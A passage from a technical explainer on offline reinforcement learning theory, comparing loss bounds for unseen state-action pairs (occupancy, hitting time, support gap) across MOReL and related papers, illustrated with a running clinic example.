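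The logarithm also disappears if the gap is measured by hitting time instead of occupancy. The guarantee has a sharper form, 2R × E[γᵀ]/(1−γ), where T is the optimal policy's hitting time. In an episode that starts at state 1, T is 1 whatever the chain's length, and the unseen pairs that follow add nothing to the bound. With the original p₀ and γ = 0.999, the sharper form limits the loss to 28.9, and the worst version of the chain forces a loss of 13.5. The limit is slightly more than twice the forced loss, and most of that factor comes from the unused negative rewards.

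### Larger values of ε

The proposition covers ε only up to (1−γ)/L. For larger ε, Kidambi and colleagues reuse the problem built for ε = (1−γ)/L and conclude that every learner has "constant factor suboptimality" on at least one problem. Reusing the problem is valid, but the conclusion is too strong if "constant factor" means a fixed share of the range of possible values, 2R/(1−γ).

Substituting the threshold into the printed bound gives R/(4(1−γ)L²). This grows with the horizon, but it is only 1/(8L²) of the range. That share is 0.6% at γ = 0.99 and 0.26% at γ = 0.999, and it tends to zero as γ approaches 1.

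Just above the threshold, even a better proof could not establish a loss of a fixed share of the range, because the upper bound limits the algorithm's loss to about 1/L of the range. That share is 22% at γ = 0.99 and 14% at γ = 0.999, and it also tends to zero, though slowly, as γ approaches 1.

For the loss to stay a fixed share of the range, ε must be proportional to 1−γ, which is larger than the threshold by a factor of L. The single-decision problem produces such a loss at ε = 1−γ, where every learner loses at least γ/2 of the range with only two unseen actions. The chain can also produce such a loss if every episode starts at state 1, but its optimal policy then has an unseen occupancy of about 10L(1−γ). At γ = 0.999 that is 0.066, or 66 times the occupancy required in the single-decision problem.

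## Why is the bound tight?

A lower bound is tight if some algorithm never loses much more than the bound. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues propose in the same paper as the chain, comes very close to the bound. It plans as if every action whose outcome it cannot predict led to the worst possible outcome.

### The pessimistic MDP

The idealised version of MOReL has four steps:

1. Learn a model of the transition probabilities from the dataset.
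2. Mark each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the algorithm can guarantee that the model's distribution over next states is within α of the true one in total variation distance. This means that the two distributions never differ by more than α in the probability they give to any event.
3. Build a pessimistic MDP. Known pairs behave as the model predicts. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which no action leaves and which earns −R at every step.
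4. Find the best policy for the pessimistic MDP.

A state-action pair is unknown if the algorithm can't guarantee that its model is accurate there, though the model may still happen to be right. A pair with no records is unknown unless the model can generalise to it from other pairs, and a pair with very few records may be unknown too.

At the clinic, the only unknown pair is (acute, B). In the pessimistic MDP, drug B sends acute patients to HALT, where they earn −1 at every later visit. The pessimistic MDP is therefore the same as the harmful version of the clinic. With γ = 0.9, an acute patient has a value of 0 on drug A and −9 on drug B, so the planner chooses drug A for everyone. That policy has a value of 8 in both the pessimistic MDP and the real clinic, because it never uses the unknown pair. The optimal policy has a true value of 9.8 but a pessimistic value of only 6.2, so the planner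 does not choose it.

### How far the pessimistic value can be from the true value

Suppose for now that the model is exactly right about the starting states and the known pairs. For any policy π, let T be the first step at which it uses an unknown pair. If we run π in the real MDP and in the pessimistic one with the same random draws, the two runs are identical before step T. From step T on, the pessimistic run earns −R at every step, while the real run earns between −R and R.

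The real run therefore never earns less than the pessimistic one, so the pessimistic value of a policy never exceeds its true value. The real run also earns at most 2R more at each step from T on. With discounting, this adds up to at most

2R × (γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = 2Rγᵀ/(1−γ)

Write J_p(π) for the policy's value in the pessimistic MDP. Averaging over runs gives

0 ≤ J(π) − J_p(π) ≤ 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

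For the optimal policy at the clinic, E[γᵀ] is 0.2, so the limit is 4. The actual difference is only 3.6 because HALT starts to reduce reward one visit after the patient takes drug B. Kidambi and colleagues' formal definition has the same delay, since an unknown pair keeps its ordinary reward and only HALT earns −R. Their proof instead applies −R starting at the unknown pair itself. Their bound is correct either way, but under the formal definition one can multiply it by γ, which gives exactly 3.6 here.

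Estimation errors add two more terms. If the estimated distribution of starting states is at distance D from the true one, it changes a policy's value by at most 2RD/(1−γ). For the transition model, let a run in the estimated MDP and a run in the exact one share their random draws as far as possible. At each known pair they move to the same next state with probability at least 1−α. The probability that they have separated by step t is then at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ, which is no more than tα, and each step after that can cost up to 2R. The total is at most

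2Rα × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = 2γRα/(1−γ)²

Let e be the sum of these two terms. Theorem 1 of the MOReL paper combines the three parts. For any policy, the pessimistic value is at most e above the true value and at most e + 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ] below it.

### From values to a guarantee

Let π̂ be the policy that the planner returns, and let the planning error be the amount by which π̂ falls short of the best policy in the pessimistic MDP. Three inequalities connect π̂ to the optimal policy π*:

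- J(π̂) ≥ J_p(π̂) − e, because the pessimistic value cannot be far above the true one.
- J_p(π̂) ≥ J_p(π*) − planning error, because π* was available to the planner.
- J_p(π*) ≥ J(π*) − e − 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ], where T is now the hitting time of π*.

Chaining them gives Corollary 2 of the paper:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ planning error + 2e + 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

The only hitting time in this bound is the optimal policy's. The learned policy may also visit unknown state-action pairs, but its pessimistic value already accounts for the worst possible outcome of doing so, so the bound needs no extra term for it.

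Lemma 5 is the inequality between hitting time and occupancy given earlier, E[γᵀ] ≤ d(U)/(1−γ), applied here to the unknown pairs. If the optimal policy has an occupancy of ε on them, the last term of Corollary 2 is at most

2Rε/(1−γ)²

The two factors of 1/(1−γ) have the same origins as in the lower bound.

### Which parts of the loss disappear with more data

The terms of Corollary 2 behave differently as the dataset grows.

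| Source of loss | Limit on its size | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated starting states | 4RD/(1−γ) | Disappears |
| Model errors on known pairs | 4γRα/(1−γ)² | Disappears |
| Imperfect planning | Planning error | Depends on computation, not on data |
| Unknown pairs | 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ] | Remains if the optimal policy needs pairs that the logging policy never uses |

The model has to be quite accurate for the loss from its errors to be small. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a tolerance of α = 0.001 still allows a loss of about 40, a fifth of the range of values. A stricter tolerance lowers this loss but leaves more state-action pairs unknown until the dataset is large enough.

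Kidambi and colleagues' Lemma 3 shows that both problems disappear in a finite MDP if the logged trajectories are independent and their number, n, is large enough. Every state-action pair that the logging policy uses then becomes known with high probability, and the estimation terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The n needed depends on the smallest positive occupancy under the logging policy. If that occupancy is 0.001, n must be on the order of a million, times a constant and a logarithm.

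The same lemma compares the learned policy with the logging policy. Once every state-action pair the logging policy can visit is known, that policy never reaches an unknown pair, so its hitting time is infinite and the last term is zero. With enough data and good planning, MOReL therefore does at least about as well as the logging policy, even if the dataset covers the optimal policy poorly.

### The constants match

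Every learner loses at least (1 − 1/m) × 2γRε/(1−γ)² on some version of the single-decision problem with m unseen actions. With unlimited data, exact planning and no generalisation to missing pairs, MOReL loses at most 2Rε/(1−γ)² on any problem. The lower bound is therefore γ(1 − 1/m) times the upper bound, with no logarithmic factor. Kidambi and colleagues compare their guarantee only with the chain, so their paper does not include this match.

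For γ = 0.999, R = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the upper bound is 200. The lower bound approaches it as the number of unseen actions grows:

| Unseen actions, m | Loss that no learner can avoid | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 179.8 | 90% |
| 100 | 197.8 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 199.6 | 99.8% |

No algorithm can achieve the guarantee with a constant smaller than 2 for every γ and every number of actions. A constant of 1.9, for instance, would give a guarantee of 190, but every learner loses more than that with 100 unseen actions.

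The small remaining factor of γ disappears whether or not the rewards are known. If they are, as Kidambi and colleagues assume, their formal definition improves the upper bound to 2γRε/(1−γ)², and the ratio of the bounds is exactly 1 − 1/m. If they are not, the pessimistic MDP has to assign −R to the unknown pair itself. But the single-decision problem also gets harder, because the right action can now earn R at the first step while every other action, including the logged one, earns −R. A mistake then reduces the return by 2R/(1−γ), and the ratio is again 1 − 1/m.

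The same problem shows that the analysis of MOReL is tight. In the pessimistic MDP, every unseen action leads to HALT and the logged action leads to the bad state. Both states earn −R forever, so all the actions tie. If the planner picks the logged action, it loses the full 199.8. That is twice the unavoidable loss when there are two unseen actions, but only slightly more than the unavoidable loss when there are many.

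### Can other rules match the bound?

Pessimism is the opposite of the usual advice for learners that can collect new data, which is to be optimistic about actions they have rarely tried. Trying such an action either yields a high reward or corrects the learner's estimate. Steier calls optimism counterproductive offline, where the learner can't collect new data to correct its estimates.

Results on bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, complicate this view. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied rules that choose the action with the highest score, defined as its average recorded reward plus c/√n, where n is the number of records of that action. The rule is optimistic if c is positive and pessimistic if c is negative. If c = 0, it is the greedy rule, which picks the action with the best average. They proved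 that all of these rules have the smallest possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as |c| is not too large.

The bound is tight because the worst case depends on the action with the fewest records. If that action has n records, no rule can estimate its mean reward with an error much smaller than 1/√n. The class includes problems where the action is slightly better than the alternatives, on which a pessimistic rule fails, and problems where it is slightly worse, on which an optimistic rule fails. Xiao and colleagues say this challenges earlier claims that pessimism is optimal.

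Their result doesn't carry over to the bound on unseen pairs because it assumes at least one record of every action, and its class of problems places no limit on how badly the data cover the best action. The bound applies to problems where the optimal policy's unseen occupancy is at most ε, and optimism can do far worse than the bound on those problems.

Suppose every episode starts in a state with two actions, one logged and one unseen. The logged action leads to a reward of 0.99R at every later step, and the unseen action leads to −R at every later step. An optimistic learner scores the unseen action as if it led to R forever, and takes it. With γ = 0.999 and R = 1, it loses about 1,988 in value out of a range of 2,000. The optimal policy never uses the unseen action, so ε is 0 and a pessimistic learner loses nothing.

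A learner that scores unseen actions as if they earned 0 at every step fails in the same way when the logged action earns −0.01R. It takes the unseen action and loses about 989, again with ε = 0. For any fixed score above the minimum, there is a problem where the logged action scores just below it and the unseen action has a disastrous outcome. Among rules that give unseen actions a fixed score, only the pessimistic one keeps its loss in proportion to ε.

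A learner that randomises has a little more freedom. Suppose the logged action leads to nearly the maximum reward, and the learner takes the disastrous unseen action with probability q. It loses about q × 2γR/(1−γ), so to stay within the bound 2γRε/(1−γ)², q must be at most about ε/(1−γ), which is 0.1 for the numbers in the table. A learner can therefore match the bound without being pessimistic everywhere, but it has to avoid unseen actions in most episodes where the data contain a good alternative. In the few episodes where the data contain no good alternative, it may guess at random, which does better than pessimism in the single-decision problem.

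### The case for pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general reason to prefer caution. Suppose a learner estimates the value of every policy and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its loss is at most the sum of two errors:

- how much it underestimates the best policy
- how much it overestimates any policy at all

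The second error, overestimating a policy, is much harder to control, because one bad policy with an inflated estimate is enough to mislead the learner. In the MOReL proof, the pessimistic MDP overestimates no policy, apart from estimation error, so the only other error is its underestimate of the optimal policy, which is at most 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ].

In one example, a bandit has 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first gives 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 records in the dataset. Each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.01 and has one record. At least one of those 999 single records almost certainly shows a reward of 1, which gives its action a perfect average. A greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest average in the dataset, therefore picks a bad action nearly every time and loses 0.98 in expected reward. A pessimistic rule picks the action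 with the highest lower confidence bound, a value that the true mean reward is unlikely to fall below. This bound is very low for an action with a single record, so the pessimistic rule picks the first action.

Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks resemble this example, since there are far more policies than records and most policies are bad. In their analysis, full pessimism removes the term for the worst overestimate but doubles the allowance for uncertainty about the best policy. They expect the ideal degree of pessimism to lie between none and full.

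*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* gives a related argument for problems with many states. Its algorithm lowers the estimated value of each state-action pair by a penalty large enough to cover the likely estimation error. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. In a finite MDP with deterministic transitions, each penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the dataset. Pairs off the optimal path do not affect the guarantee, even though the algorithm isn't given that path.

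The paper separates two causes of loss. "Spurious correlation" is the error from choosing a policy because of lucky records, as the greedy rule does among the 1,000 actions, and pessimism eliminates it. "Intrinsic uncertainty" comes from poor coverage of the optimal policy, and no algorithm can eliminate it. The extreme case is when pairs on the optimal path are missing from the data. For MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the paper proves a lower bound that matches the guarantee up to factors of the number of features and the episode length. Its conclusion that no other policy can do better with the same data holds only in the worst case.

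Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. In a bandit with two actions, every rule has some problem on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than another rule whose worst-case loss is also near the minimum. They still found reasons to favour pessimism. An optimistic rule does well if the dataset has many records of every action worse than some good one, because it can then eliminate those actions. A pessimistic rule needs many records of only one good action. If a random half of the actions have many records, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases with ten actions, but only 50% with two. These percentages compare upper bounds rather than actual losses, but simulations showed the same trend as the number of actions grew. They also assume that how often an action is recorded is unrelated to how good it is, which is unlikely to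 be true of doctors' prescriptions.

If the people who produced the data already choose well, pessimism can be more complicated than necessary. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this for bandits where the best action makes up more than half of the data, so that C* is below 2. The probability that picking the most common action fails then falls exponentially with the number of records. The guarantee for the pessimistic rule improves only with the square root of that number. They also prove that the pessimistic rule cannot be optimal both here and for larger C* unless the person applying it knows which case holds.

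### The best guaranteed value or the smallest loss

A pessimistic planner maximises the value it can guarantee, but the lower bound concerns the loss compared with the optimal policy. The two criteria can favour different policies, as the two versions of the clinic show:

| Treatment of acute patients | Value if B works | Value if B harms | Guaranteed value | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
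| All get A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Half get A, half get B | 8.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| All get B | 9.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

The pessimistic choice is to give everyone A, which guarantees a value of 8. Splitting the patients halves the worst-case loss but lowers the guaranteed value to 7.1. Jiang and Xie give a similar example with two actions, where randomising also halves the worst-case loss.

Economists who study treatment choice call the two criteria "maximin" and "minimax regret". In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is deterministic if the data determine which treatment is better, and randomises if the treatment's effect could be either positive or negative. The probabilities depend on how large the possible gain and loss are. If B could improve an acute patient's value by up to 9 but reduce it by at most 3, giving B with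 probability 3/4 limits the expected loss per acute patient to 2.25 in either case, compared with a possible loss of 9 from always giving A or 3 from always giving B.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the economist Charles Manski's 2004 criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic. For example, suppose the bad state in the single-decision problem earns −0.99R instead of −R, with γ = 0.999, R = 1 and two unseen actions. The logged action then leads to a return of about −989 and HALT to −999, so a pessimistic planner takes the logged action. To avoid a return that is 10 lower, it gives up any chance of one that is 1,988 higher.

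Maximin can also fail to recommend anything. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that if both treatments have unknown effects and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every decision rule is maximin. The tie between HALT and the bad state in the original single-decision problem is similar. The same paper shows that minimax regret can also be indecisive, since several rules can have the same smallest worst-case regret but recommend different treatments from the same data.

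Both criteria depend only on worst cases. A Bayesian learner instead assigns probabilities to the MDPs that fit the data and maximises its average value over them. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for this approach, which treats unseen actions as uncertain rather than bad. If a pharmacologist thought B had a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of doing harm, giving it to every acute patient would have an average value of 9.44, compared with 8 for giving everyone A.

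## How should the unseen part be measured?

The bounds so far measure the optimal policy's reliance on unseen pairs either by its occupancy of them or by E[γᵀ], the discounted chance of ever reaching them. The choice makes no difference in the single-decision problem, because the optimal policy uses an unseen pair at most once per episode, but it matters a great deal when the policy uses unseen pairs repeatedly.

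Suppose that drug B controls acute illness but does not cure it. An acute patient on B earns 1 at each visit and stays acute. Everything else at the clinic is as before, with γ = 0.9, R = 1 and one patient in five acute. The optimal policy now gives an acute patient B at every visit instead of only the first, so its occupancy of the pair (acute, B) rises from 0.02 to 0.2. E[γᵀ] is still 0.2. A learner that gives everyone A loses 2, compared with 1.8 when B was a cure.

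The occupancy bound, 2Rε/(1−γ)², rises from 4 to 40, which makes it useless because values at the clinic lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. The hitting-time bound, 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ], stays at 4.

### Why only the first visit counts

More generally, if the optimal policy enters the unseen region at time 0 with probability q and never leaves, its occupancy there and E[γᵀ] both equal q. The occupancy bound is then 2Rq/(1−γ)² and the hitting-time bound is 2Rq/(1−γ), which is a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99. With q = 0.1 and R = 1, the bounds are 2,000 and 20, and the range of values is 200.

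The hitting-time bound includes the largest possible loss at every step from the first unseen pair onwards, so later visits add nothing. The occupancy bound adds a full horizon's worth of reward for each visit, discounted by when the visit occurs. If a policy visits the unseen region at every step, the occupancy bound counts the same later rewards many times.

For any policy, the two measures satisfy

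d(U) ≤ E[γᵀ] ≤ d(U)/(1−γ)

Kidambi and colleagues prove the right-hand inequality. The left-hand one holds because a policy can spend at most all of its remaining time in U, and the two sides are equal when it never leaves.

The same occupancy can therefore carry very different risks. Let γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, so the occupancy bound is 20. The hitting-time bound is also 20 if one episode in ten uses an unseen pair once, at time 0, but it is 0.2 if one episode in a thousand enters the unseen region at time 0 and stays there. Kidambi and colleagues remark that the hitting-time form "can be significantly better". The occupancy bound can be larger by a factor of up to the effective horizon.

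Hitting time also simplifies the lower bound. In the single-decision problem E[γᵀ] equals p, the probability of starting at u, so on some version every learner loses at least

(1 − 1/m) × 2γR/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

This lower bound holds for any value of E[γᵀ] up to 1, whereas the occupancy-based formula levels off at ε = 1−γ. The upper bound has the same form without the factor γ(1 − 1/m), so the two bounds match up to that factor over the whole range.

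### The same measure with a fixed number of steps

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, study undiscounted episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They allow any logging policy, including that of a "clumsy doctor" who always uses the same treatment. For their analysis, they add an absorbing state with zero reward. Every state-action pair with no record in the dataset earns zero reward and leads to that state, which has the same role as HALT in MOReL.

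Their Theorem 5.1 limits the loss, with high probability and for a large enough dataset, to a lasting term plus estimation errors. The lasting term is

Σₕ Pr(the optimal policy has used an unseen pair before step h), for h = 2, …, H+1

The unseen part can be measured by the total time that the optimal policy would spend in the absorbing state. This equals the average number of steps left when the policy first uses an unseen state-action pair, including that step, with 0 counted for episodes in which it never uses one. The measure is at most the horizon H, and it is 0 if the data cover the optimal policy.

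If patients at the clinic make exactly ten visits, the lasting term is 0.2 × 10 = 2, whether B cures acute patients or only controls their illness. The loss from giving everyone A is 1.8 if B is a cure and 2 if it only controls the illness.

The expected discounted time in the absorbing state is E[γᵀ]/(1−γ), where T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unseen pair. Multiplying this by 2R, the most a policy can lose at one step, gives the hitting-time bound. The absorbing-state and hitting-time measures therefore differ only by a constant factor.

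The estimation errors in the theorem shrink as the number of episodes grows. They come only from the steps the optimal policy takes before it first uses an unseen state-action pair. Poor estimates for later steps add nothing, because the term that doesn't shrink already counts all the reward from that point on as lost.

Yin and Wang let the transition probabilities change from step to step. A record of an acute patient on B at the fifth visit then gives no information about B at the first visit, so the same state-action pair can be covered at one step and unseen at another.

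They call the lasting term the "must-suffer" gap. Theorem 5.1 proves only that the loss is no larger than this term, but in the worst case a loss of that order is unavoidable. In the single-decision problem over H steps, with rewards of 1 for the right action and at G and 0 for everything else, every learner loses at least (1 − 1/m)pH on some version, while the lasting term is pH. The loss on a particular problem can be far smaller.

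### Can a bound exceed the largest possible loss?

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1−γ). Yin and Wang object that some earlier bounds are of order 1/(1−γ)² when the data miss part of what the optimal policy needs, so those bounds cannot describe the real loss. They cite as examples a bound by Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, and Theorem 1 of the MOReL paper.

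The objection holds for MOReL's occupancy bound (Lemma 3 of the paper). That bound exceeds the range of values, 2R/(1−γ), whenever ε is greater than 1−γ. Capping it at the range would not help much. In the example with q = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the capped bound is 200, still ten times the hitting-time bound.

Theorem 1 uses the hitting time T. Since E[γᵀ] is at most 1, the term for unseen pairs is at most 2R/(1−γ). The theorem also has a term with a squared horizon, 2γRα/(1−γ)², but it accounts for errors in the learned model and goes to zero as the dataset grows.

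Yin and Wang make a similar point about *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, whose guarantee adds up a penalty for every state-action pair along the optimal path. An unseen pair has a penalty of order H, so a path of H unseen pairs gives a guarantee of order H², although an episode can lose at most H.

Their criticism of Liu and colleagues is correct, but that paper's bound is easy to misread because its informal description of ε doesn't match the formal definition. Liu and colleagues treat a pair as covered if its estimated probability in the data is at least a threshold b. Their bound includes a term, V_max × ε/(1−γ), that remains however large the dataset is. Here V_max is the largest possible value, and ε limits how much a policy uses pairs below the threshold. The text describes ε as the probability of "escaping to state-actions with insufficient data during an episode",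 but the formal definition uses the policy's normalised occupancy of those pairs.

At the original clinic, where B is a cure, V_max is 10 and the occupancy is 0.02, so the lasting term is 10 × 0.02/0.1 = 2. The probability of escaping is 0.2, and using it in place of the occupancy would give 10 × 0.2/0.1 = 20, twice the largest possible loss. The factor of 1/(1−γ) converts an occupancy into a limit on that probability, so with the probability itself, V_max × 0.2 = 2 is enough.

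Lowering the threshold b counts more policies as covered, but the estimation error in the bound grows in proportion to 1/b. Liu and colleagues also argue that the threshold should apply to state-action pairs, not to the probability of an action given the state. If a state occurs only once in the data, the recorded action has an estimated probability of 1 there, even though only one record supports it. In one of their test problems, earlier algorithms at first did worse with more data because they relied on rare events that had begun to appear. The problem went away with very large datasets.

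### The best policy that the data cover

Hitting time measures how soon the optimal policy leaves the data, but not how much better that policy is than the alternatives. A learner loses little by keeping to the logged action if it is nearly as good as the unseen one.

Liu and colleagues account for this by comparing their algorithm with any policy the data cover well, not only with the optimal one. For a policy that never uses an uncovered pair, ε is 0, so the lasting term vanishes. With enough data, and function classes that can represent the relevant values and policies, the algorithm does about as well as the best such policy.

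That leaves the difference in value between the optimal policy and the best covered policy. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) bases the "support gap" on this difference. At the original clinic, the best covered policy gives everyone A, so the gap is 9.8 − 8 = 1.8.

The support gap also limits MOReL's loss if data are unlimited, planning is exact and the model does not generalise to missing pairs. The best covered policy has the same value in the pessimistic MDP as in the real one, and the planner picks a policy that scores at least as well. The gap, in turn, is never larger than the hitting-time bound, because a covered policy could imitate the optimal one until it is about to use an unseen pair and then switch to logged actions. Altogether,

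loss ≤ support gap ≤ 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ] ≤ 2R/(1−γ)² × d*(U)

The table shows how much these quantities can differ from one another in four versions of the clinic, all with γ = 0.9 and R = 1. In the third version, an acute patient on A earns 0.89 at each visit instead of 0, so A is worth 8.9 to that patient, while B is worth 9.

| Version of the clinic | Occupancy | E[γᵀ] | Occupancy bound | Hitting-time bound | Support gap |
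|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cures acute patients | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| B only controls the illness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| B cures, but A is nearly as good | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| B cures, but only one patient in a million is acute | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.000009 |

The first and third versions have the same occupancy, hitting time and bounds, but the support gap is 90 times larger in the first.

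A learner can lose less than the support gap by choosing an unseen action, so the gap is not a lower bound on every learner's loss. In the single-decision problem with two unseen actions, γ = 0.99, R = 1 and p = 0.1, the support gap is 19.8, but a learner that guesses at random loses only 9.9.

### A formula that undercounts

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also give a formula for the support gap in their Theorem 6, which they describe as valid for any data coverage. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is the total time the optimal policy spends on unsupported pairs, apart from an arbitrarily small constant.

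This formula underestimates the gap when the optimal policy passes through an unseen pair and then returns to covered ones. Suppose again that B cures acute patients and that everyone makes ten visits. The optimal policy uses the unseen pair only at the first visit, with probability 0.2, so the formula gives 0.2. But the best covered policy earns nothing from acute patients, while the optimal policy earns 1 at each of their last nine visits, so the true gap is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The algorithm in the paper uses only actions that the logging policy sometimes takes, so it loses at least 1.8 however many records it has.

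The proof compares the real MDP with one in which unsupported pairs lead to an absorbing state, and wrongly assumes that the optimal policy spends the same time on covered pairs in both. Cured patients continue to earn rewards in the real MDP but remain in the absorbing state in the other. This counterexample comes from checking the formula against the clinic example, not from a published correction. Yin and Wang's sum, which gives 2 here, corrects the bound.

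Time on unseen pairs is the right measure if an unseen action affects only that step's reward and not the next state. Each use of an unseen pair then loses at most one step's reward, so hitting time overstates the loss by counting the rest of the episode. The formula also gives the right answer, 2, when B only controls the illness, because acute patients then use the unseen pair at all ten visits.

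### What a learner can work out from its data

Occupancy, hitting time and the support gap all depend on the optimal policy, which the learner does not know. The learner can still calculate an upper bound on its loss by finding the best possible value if every unseen pair led to the highest reward forever, then subtracting the best value in the pessimistic MDP. If its estimates for the recorded pairs are accurate, the optimal value is at most the first value, and the pessimistic policy's true value is at least the second.

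At the original clinic, the two values are 10 and 8, so the loss is at most 2. If A gives acute patients a reward of 0.89 at each visit, the values are 10 and 9.78, and the loss is at most 0.22. The records alone are then enough to show that little value can be lost, although the hitting-time bound is still 4. In the single-decision problem with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the same calculation bounds the loss at 19.9, almost the hitting-time bound of 20, because the logged action leads to the worst possible state.

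### What an infinite C* does and does not imply

The concentrability coefficient C* is infinite in all four versions of the clinic, although the support gap ranges from 2 down to nine millionths.

For this reason, a proof that coverage of the optimal policy is necessary does not show that the loss is large on every problem with an infinite C*. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove necessity with a bandit version of the single-decision problem, in which one of two unseen actions has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. Every learner loses at least 1/2 for at least one choice of which unseen action has the reward. If that reward were 0.001 instead, the same argument would only prove a loss of at least 0.0005, and C* would still be infinite.

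In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) writes that if C* is infinite, "no algorithm can guarantee suboptimality better than the behavioral policy". This is not true of every such problem, as the improvement from 6 to 8 at the original clinic shows.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP, with a low enough threshold b, their algorithm does at least as well as the logging policy, up to errors that shrink with more data and computation. The data need not cover an optimal policy. The MOReL paper has a similar guarantee. Neither result guarantees a strict improvement over the logging policy, but improvement is possible whenever the data cover a better policy.

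Rawat's statement is true if it means that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every problem with an infinite C*. Suppose the clinic's doctors had given A to every patient, acute or well. The records would then cover only the doctors' own policy, and B might harm anyone who took it. A learner could match the doctors' value of 8 by copying them, but it could not guarantee more.

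## Can missing data matter where the optimal policy spends no time in the long run?

When a problem has no natural end and early rewards matter no more than late ones, the usual goal is to maximize the average reward per step over an endless run. With this goal, the loss from missing data need not be proportional to occupancy.

At the original clinic, where drug B cures acute patients, the optimal policy gives B to a fifth of patients, only once each. Over an endless series of visits, the fraction in which an acute patient receives B is therefore zero. Yet a learner that gives everyone A leaves those patients acute permanently, so its average reward per visit is 0.8 instead of 1. The discounted loss per step of effective horizon is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 0.198 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches the same difference of 0.2 as γ approaches 1.

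The gap matters at the clinic because some patients start out acute. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) found in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that a learner can also fail because it lacks data about a state that the optimal policy never enters from a good start.

### Average reward and transient states

The average reward, or gain, of a policy from a given starting state is

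ρ = lim (1/N) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N₋₁] as N grows without limit

Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, call a state recurrent under a policy if an agent that starts there is certain to return in finite time. Any other state is transient, and in a finite MDP the agent eventually leaves it for good. If a policy has a single group of recurrent states, all reachable from one another, its average reward is the same from every start. Its stationary distribution μ gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Occupancy approaches μ as γ approaches 1, so the occupancy of transient states approaches zero.

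A state that the optimal policy leaves for good may be one where the learned policy gets stuck. At the clinic, for example, the acute state is transient under the optimal policy but recurrent under the policy that gives everyone A. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) ignores transient states in one of its proofs, but only those that are transient under every policy, since a finite number of steps cannot change a long-run average.

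### A two-state example

Zurek and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states. State 1 pays 1 at every step and state 2 pays 0. Each state has two actions, "stay" and "leave". "Stay" never moves the agent, and "leave" usually doesn't either: it succeeds with probability 1/m in state 1 and 1/T in state 2. (Here m and T are numbers that set how rare the moves are, not the number of unseen actions and the hitting time of earlier formulas.)

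With m = 1,000 and T = 10, the four deterministic policies do as follows:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Leave | 1 |
| Leave | Leave | 0.99 |
| Stay | Stay | 1 from state 1, 0 from state 2 |
| Leave | Stay | 0 |

The first policy is optimal, and its stationary distribution lies entirely on state 1. Suppose the dataset has m records of each action in state 1 and T records of each action in state 2. The chance that none of them shows a move is

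(1 − 1/m)ᵐ × (1 − 1/T)ᵀ

which is about e⁻², or 0.135, when both numbers are large, and 0.128 here. "Stay" and "leave" then look exactly alike in both states. Pessimism doesn't help, because the two actions in each state have the same number of records and the same recorded outcomes, and so receive the same penalty.

When no move appears in the data, a learner that must return a deterministic policy has to guess. There are four ways to assign the labels "stay" and "leave" to the actions, and under one of them, whatever policy the learner picks is the one in the last row of the table. So for at least one assignment, the learner returns that policy in at least a quarter of these cases, or about 3% of the time overall. An agent following it enters state 2 after about 1,000 steps and never comes back.

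The large loss comes from not having learned how to return, rather than from choosing "leave" in state 1. The policy in the second row of the table makes the same mistake in state 1 but loses only 1% of the reward, because it recovers from each departure in about ten steps.

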